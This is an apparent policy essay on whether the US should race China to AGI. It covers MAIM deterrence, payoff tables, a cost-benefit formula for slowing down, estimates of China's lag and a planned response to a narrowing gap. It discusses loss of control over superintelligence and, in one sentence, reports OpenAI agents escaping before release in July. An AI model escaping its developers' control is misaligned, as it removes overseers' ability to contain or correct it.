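A country can deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival succeeds, so it has to know when its rival is getting close. It might miss an advance in algorithms that needs no new buildings. Its rival could keep copies of a model in several places, spread training across many sites or move it underground.

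Sabotage may only delay a rival's programme, or make the rival more determined. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon installed more. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to start a more serious and secret nuclear weapons programme.

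False alarms would be even more dangerous under MAIM than they were during the missile gap, because a nuclear power might respond by bombing another's data centre rather than by building missiles it didn't need. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 large AI projects, 50 are real attempts to dominate other countries. If spies correctly identify 40 of these but also raise the alarm about 95 of the 950 ordinary projects, about 70% of the alarms are false.

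*Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. If governments believe AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, they have a reason to attack a rival before it develops AGI, especially if the rival can't convincingly promise not to dominate them. MAIM could turn this fear into official policy. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack could leave a country overconfident in a crisis, because it wouldn't know its systems were compromised.

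The threat might still deter an openly declared project to dominate the world, and *Against racing to AGI* allows for carefully designed deterrence. But a government that relied on MAIM would need much better information about its rival than it has now. Inspectors could show it that a suspicious data centre was only serving customers, and a working hotline would let it ask questions before it attacked.

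## What should a cautious developer or government do if a rival is catching up?

The United States and China may not agree on limits before one of them has to decide how fast to develop AGI. A government that slows its companies while a rival is close could lose the race, but hurrying them could help cause a disaster. Supporters of racing often take both dangers seriously.

### The case for racing

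Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to automate labour as well as invent weapons. Economic growth could then reach tens of per cent a year, and robot factories could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. These quantities would give the leading country a decisive advantage even without a "godlike" invention. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it can spend some months on safety at the most dangerous point and still finish first.

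Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly writes, in a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that in early 2025 he wanted to use chip controls to keep a two-year lead and use part of it to work on safety. If the US and China were level, he said, each would have to worry about what the other was building and whether the other would dominate it, a "terrible dilemma" with no good options.

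Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that a country with much better AI could break into its rival's banks while using the same AI to protect its own, leaving the victim no proportionate way to hit back. It also predicts that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Anthropic makes the same prediction, though it competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

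Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a lead partly in order to slow down. But nobody has said how big that lead has to be, which is the weakness of their plan. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, she got no clear answer, and the policies she looked at seemed to be based on the idea that a bigger lead is always better. A government that thinks this way might never decide that its lead is big enough to slow down for safety.

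### What racing has to assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

They accept all four for much of the paper and argue that racing is still a bad idea. One of their reasons is that much of today's safety research aims to detect when a model has become dangerous, and a developer that has to keep racing gains little from that warning.

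They also doubt the second assumption. A country may need to be many steps ahead of its rival to dominate it, and a rival that copies or steals each new model never falls that far behind.

They show how these points change the choice with a set of payoffs for one country:

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
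| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Also doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but if the rival races, the country still does better by racing too (1 instead of 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that will race no matter what. They think no such rival exists, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

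Their case depends heavily on how large this influence is. They warn against relying on the exact payoffs, but the last row can give a rough idea of how large it must be. If the rival is 90% likely to race when this country does, racing is worth 1.2 on average. Holding back is worth more only if it brings the rival's chance of racing below 60%. China's record so far doesn't show that American restraint would have such a large effect, especially on Chinese companies that have commercial reasons to build AGI. Restraint might have more effect on the Chinese government, which doesn't seem to have decided to race.

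### Could a country win and still lose?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. Suppose that superintelligence really would let its first owner defeat every other army, and that governments know this. The leader then has to get past three dangers:

- **War.** A rival that expects to be at the leader's mercy has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished.
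- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. To give one country such an advantage, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which leaves little time to learn to control it.
- **Tyranny at home.** The few people who control the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American victory could end the democracy that it was meant to protect.

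If rivals can keep up by stealing the leader's work, the leader gains little by racing. If they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the leader might avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leader might hide its project, but the project's size would make that hard. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

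Racing could also go badly if superintelligence doesn't bring a decisive advantage. In a post at Convergence Analysis, Katzke's research group, Mateusz says the two countries might then end up in another Cold War, with more dangerous weapons and no winner. Mateusz points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents.

A supporter of racing could accept much of this and still want to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman criticise a race to a single all-powerful system, and say keeping a general lead in technology is a different policy. Amodei's fear of Chinese drones and Noahpinion's fear of cyberattacks depend only on a rival gaining a large, temporary advantage. In that case, a rival's victory would be bad but not final, and there would be some risk of losing control, though it wouldn't be likely. A government can't decide what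 to do by logic alone, so it has to compare these risks.

### When does slowing down pay?

A simple formula can help with the comparison. Let *e* be enmity, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues: how bad a rival's win is, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as catastrophe). Slowing down pays if

fall in the risk of catastrophe > rise in the rival's chance of winning × *e*.

A catastrophe caused by the rival's AI counts as a catastrophe, not as a win for the rival.

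Suppose slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but raises the rival's chance of winning from 10% to 25%. Slowing down is then better if the rival's win would be less than two-thirds as bad as catastrophe, because the risk of catastrophe falls by 10 points while the rival's chance of winning rises by 15. A government should therefore slow down if it thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as human extinction, but not if it thinks the two would be equally bad.

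Amodei rules out any slowdown long enough for China to pull ahead, whereas this test allows one if it removes enough danger. The test can also rule out a slowdown that Amodei's limit would permit, for instance if developers would waste the extra time.

Alarm about a rival can change every number in the formula:

| What officials believe | Risk of catastrophe if they slow down | Rival's chance if they slow down | Slowing down pays if *e* is below |
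| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original estimates | Falls from 20% to 10% | Rises from 10% to 25% | 0.67 |
| AI is less dangerous | Falls from 10% to 5% | Rises from 10% to 25% | 0.33 |
| The rival will overtake more easily | Falls from 20% to 10% | Rises from 10% to 40% | 0.33 |
| Both | Falls from 10% to 5% | Rises from 10% to 40% | 0.17 |

Alarm can also raise *e*. An official who starts with the original estimates and an *e* of 0.5 will want to slow down. If he comes to believe either alarming claim, he will want to hurry, even if his view of China stays the same.

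According to Qian, people overestimate China's chances because they hear that it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and that famous researchers are going home. But China lacks the advanced chips to use that electricity on, and of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She thinks neither the electricity nor the returning researchers would matter much during a slowdown. People also tend to confuse a rival's chance of winning with how much a slowdown would raise that chance. If a close rival has a 40% chance of winning without a delay and a one-month delay raises this to 42%, only the extra two percentage points count against the delay.

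To estimate *e*, officials have to work out what the rival would win, which could be a lead that falls far short of world domination. For example, Bauschard points out that one country could lead in solving mathematical problems while the other had more AI in its factories and hospitals.

People who fear AI can err in the other direction, by overestimating how much safer a few extra months would make it or by assuming that China would act gently if it won the race.

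The formula leaves out the rival's response to a slowdown, which could be to slow down too or to sprint. It also leaves out the possibility of a war over AI and the people who would die of diseases that faster AI might have cured. It treats the decision as final, but a government could slow down for a month, look at the evidence and decide again. This favours trying a short slowdown, since a government can end one early but can't undo a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also kill people in countries that have no say in the race, and a government that counts only its own citizens ignores those deaths.

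Companies can use the same formula, but a government should be wary of the values they assign to *e*. OpenAI and Anthropic may each dread the other's victory, but which of them wins probably matters little to the United States as a whole. The US government therefore has little reason to let competition between American companies determine how fast they develop AGI.

### How far behind is China?

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following (catching up cheaply by learning from the leader). The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compared the release dates of American and Chinese models of similar ability and found an average gap of about seven months. ChinaTalk suspects the real gap is about two months longer, because American companies often wait months to release their best models.

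The second figure also uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which found that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how models have improved with computing power in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation (training on the output of American models). ChinaTalk adds the remaining 6.5 months to the gap that Epoch AI observed.

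80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the gain from distillation as equivalent to having four times as many chips. If sixteen times the computing power, or four doublings, is worth about 13 months of progress, then each doubling is worth a little over three months and a fourfold increase is worth about 6.5 months, which fits this description. By the same rule, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months of progress.

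All of this depends on past trends continuing. Evidence about distillation is also scarce, and much of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments for R1. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months doesn't independently confirm the institute's 13 months, because ChinaTalk included the institute's estimate of distillation.

In Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a lead of a few months in research. Pacing here means limiting research, for example by capping the computing power that companies use for it, while people continue to use existing AI. Parrack assumes that this would make AI safer and asks only whether the United States can do it without losing its advantage.

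He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. An American company could therefore give up much of its computing power and still match its Chinese competitor. If China used half of its total computing power for research, the United States could match that with about an eighteenth of its own, and would have 17 times as much left as China to run AI workers for the economy and defence.

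Parrack considers three objections, and other sources help to show how serious they are.

China could pool its computing power while American companies stay divided. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one developer enough chips to match the leading American ones. If China put all its computing power into one project, leaving none for anything else, and four American companies shared their country's total equally, Parrack's 9-to-1 advantage would shrink to 2.25 to 1 for each company. CSIS still thinks China could match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but expects this to get much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions.

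Export controls could also fail. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips that China has bought, smuggled or rented will provide about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. America's advantage therefore depends partly on its own policies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China's domestic chips will remain expensive and behind the frontier in 2027 and 2028, the years it predicts will be crucial. Estimates of the advantage also vary. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the United States has 77% of computing capacity and China has 12%, a ratio of about six to one.

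The United States might misjudge the gap and lose its lead by accident. Parrack suggests that the country could leave room for error by using twice as much computing power for research as China, instead of matching it. An error would matter more if AI began to do most AI research, because a month's lead could then mean a much larger difference in ability.

### Would China slow down too?

ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies held back each new model for an extra six months of testing, their lead might stay the same or even grow, because Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. If American companies limited their research instead, ChinaTalk expects they would lose a substantial part of their lead, but probably not all of it. mtslive's *America First* adds that a company that relies on the leader's models may stay close behind without being able to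 overtake.

Holding back a release protects the public from a dangerous product, but not from a system that escapes before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Two things Amodei wants also conflict. If American companies stopped distillation completely, their lead should grow towards 13 months, but slowing down would then do less to slow China. The companies may not be able to stop it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to American models, and a model that writes software has to show its users the code. If the protections work as well as Anthropic says, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027.

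Parrack adds that pacing might slow the United States only a little overall, because accidents also cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release. This is one company's experience in one year, and a slower company might have had accidents too. Still, a fair comparison between a careful plan and a fast one would allow for accidents in the fast one.

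### A cautious plan

The most urgent step is to protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model. A rival that steals them can erase a lead immediately. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale, on which level 5 could withstand the most determined attacks by the best-equipped states. AI companies are generally at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would probably take more than a few months. A company that waits until a rival is close will therefore be too late. Strict security is expensive and can drive away good researchers. It can also frighten a rival that can no longer tell how much progress is being made, so a government that hides its models' weights should still let inspectors see how fast its AI is advancing.

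Some safety measures barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives as examples protecting whistleblowers, testing whether models can help make biological weapons, and telling the government about any that can. These are worth doing however close the rival is.

To slow down for longer, a government needs to decide how much of its lead it can give up. Suppose its best estimate of the lead is seven months, the estimate could be two months too high, and it wants to keep at least two months in reserve. It can then give up three months. Six months of research at half speed would use up all three if China continued at full speed, but only one and a half if China's progress slowed by a quarter.

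In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government decide in advance when automated AI research would become seriously dangerous. If it reached that point, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing the research this way outweigh the downsides, and they chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never came.

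Officials and developers should also decide in advance what evidence about the rival would change the plan, before anyone is frightened. For example:

| Evidence | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Outside testers find the rival closer than expected in an ability that matters for security | Repair the systems at risk, and shorten less important safety work |
| The rival caught up mainly by copying | Restrict access to new models instead of hurrying them out |
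| The rival's government moves many companies' chips to one project | Ask for an explanation, and review the plan every month |
| Inspectors confirm that the rival has slowed down | Slow down further |
| Tests show that the developer can't control its own model | Stop work on that model, however close the rival is |

The last rule will be the hardest to keep. But a developer that can't control its AI can't use it to defend anyone, so going ahead would not protect the country from its rival.

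Independent testers should check any claim that a rival has caught up. Zhang reports in *China's Mythos Moment* that Zhipu's co-founder predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. In August, Zhipu said its new model had scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Noahpinion notes that nobody had independently verified the score and that it was only one measure. The testers should use questions that neither company has seen, give both models the same tools and time, and have no financial stake in the result.

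Finally, the leader should offer to slow down further if the rival does the same. Small, equal steps are best, because neither side loses much if the other cheats. The leader should keep the offer open even if the rival refuses, since the rival may change its mind after an accident of its own.

### News that a rival is three months behind

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria said in *Kimi and Xi* that everyone in the American AI community was now "a little bit afraid", after the United States had seemed for months to be pulling further ahead.

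An American developer has a new model that could take over most of its AI research. It plans to spend four months on safety before letting it do so, because it believes its nearest Chinese rival is seven months behind. Then independent testers report that the gap is only three months.

If the developer and the government panic, the developer cancels its safety work that week and lets the model start on its successor. The government announces an emergency programme to reach superintelligence first. Other American companies drop their own tests, since they are competing with the developer too. Beijing, which had no AGI programme, takes the announcement as proof that it needs one. The developer releases its model early to show that America is still ahead, and the Chinese company begins to copy it. Nobody has had time to improve security. A few months later, the gap may still be three months,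 but both governments are now racing and nobody knows whether the American model is under control.

In a planned response, the developer first finds out what the three-month gap means. The testers measured only coding and hacking, so the gap may be larger in other abilities. If the Chinese company caught up by copying, it may struggle to take the lead, and an early release by the developer would only help it. The developer also asks how much computing power its rival has. Amodei responded similarly to DeepSeek in early 2025, telling ChinaTalk that China now had one company that could build models at or near the frontier, and that its future depended on how many chips it could get.

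Meanwhile, the government warns hospitals, banks and the armed forces to repair the flaws that such a model could find, and the developer tightens its security. The developer then estimates its options again, with government experts checking the numbers:

| Safety work | Risk of catastrophe | Rival's chance of winning | Total harm if *e* is 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 20% | 32 |
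| Two months | 13% | 27% | 29.2 |
| Four months | 10% | 40% | 34 |

The last column adds the risk of catastrophe to 0.6 times the rival's chance of winning. Two months of safety work is the best choice here, and it beats doing none for any *e* below 1. If *e* were only 0.1, the full four months would be best. These numbers are invented, but they show how a close rival can justify reducing safety work without justifying skipping it.

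The developer spends the two months on the tests that matter most for deciding whether the model can safely do research, and stops the work if the model fails them. The government uses its incident channel to tell Beijing what is happening and offers a third month of testing if the Chinese company lets outsiders confirm that it is doing the same. Making the offer leaves the Americans no worse off if Beijing refuses.

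This plan could also fail, because the testers might have missed a secret Chinese model or two months might not be enough to find a dangerous flaw. So the testers measure the gap again after four weeks. If it is five months, the developer restores the safety work it had cut.
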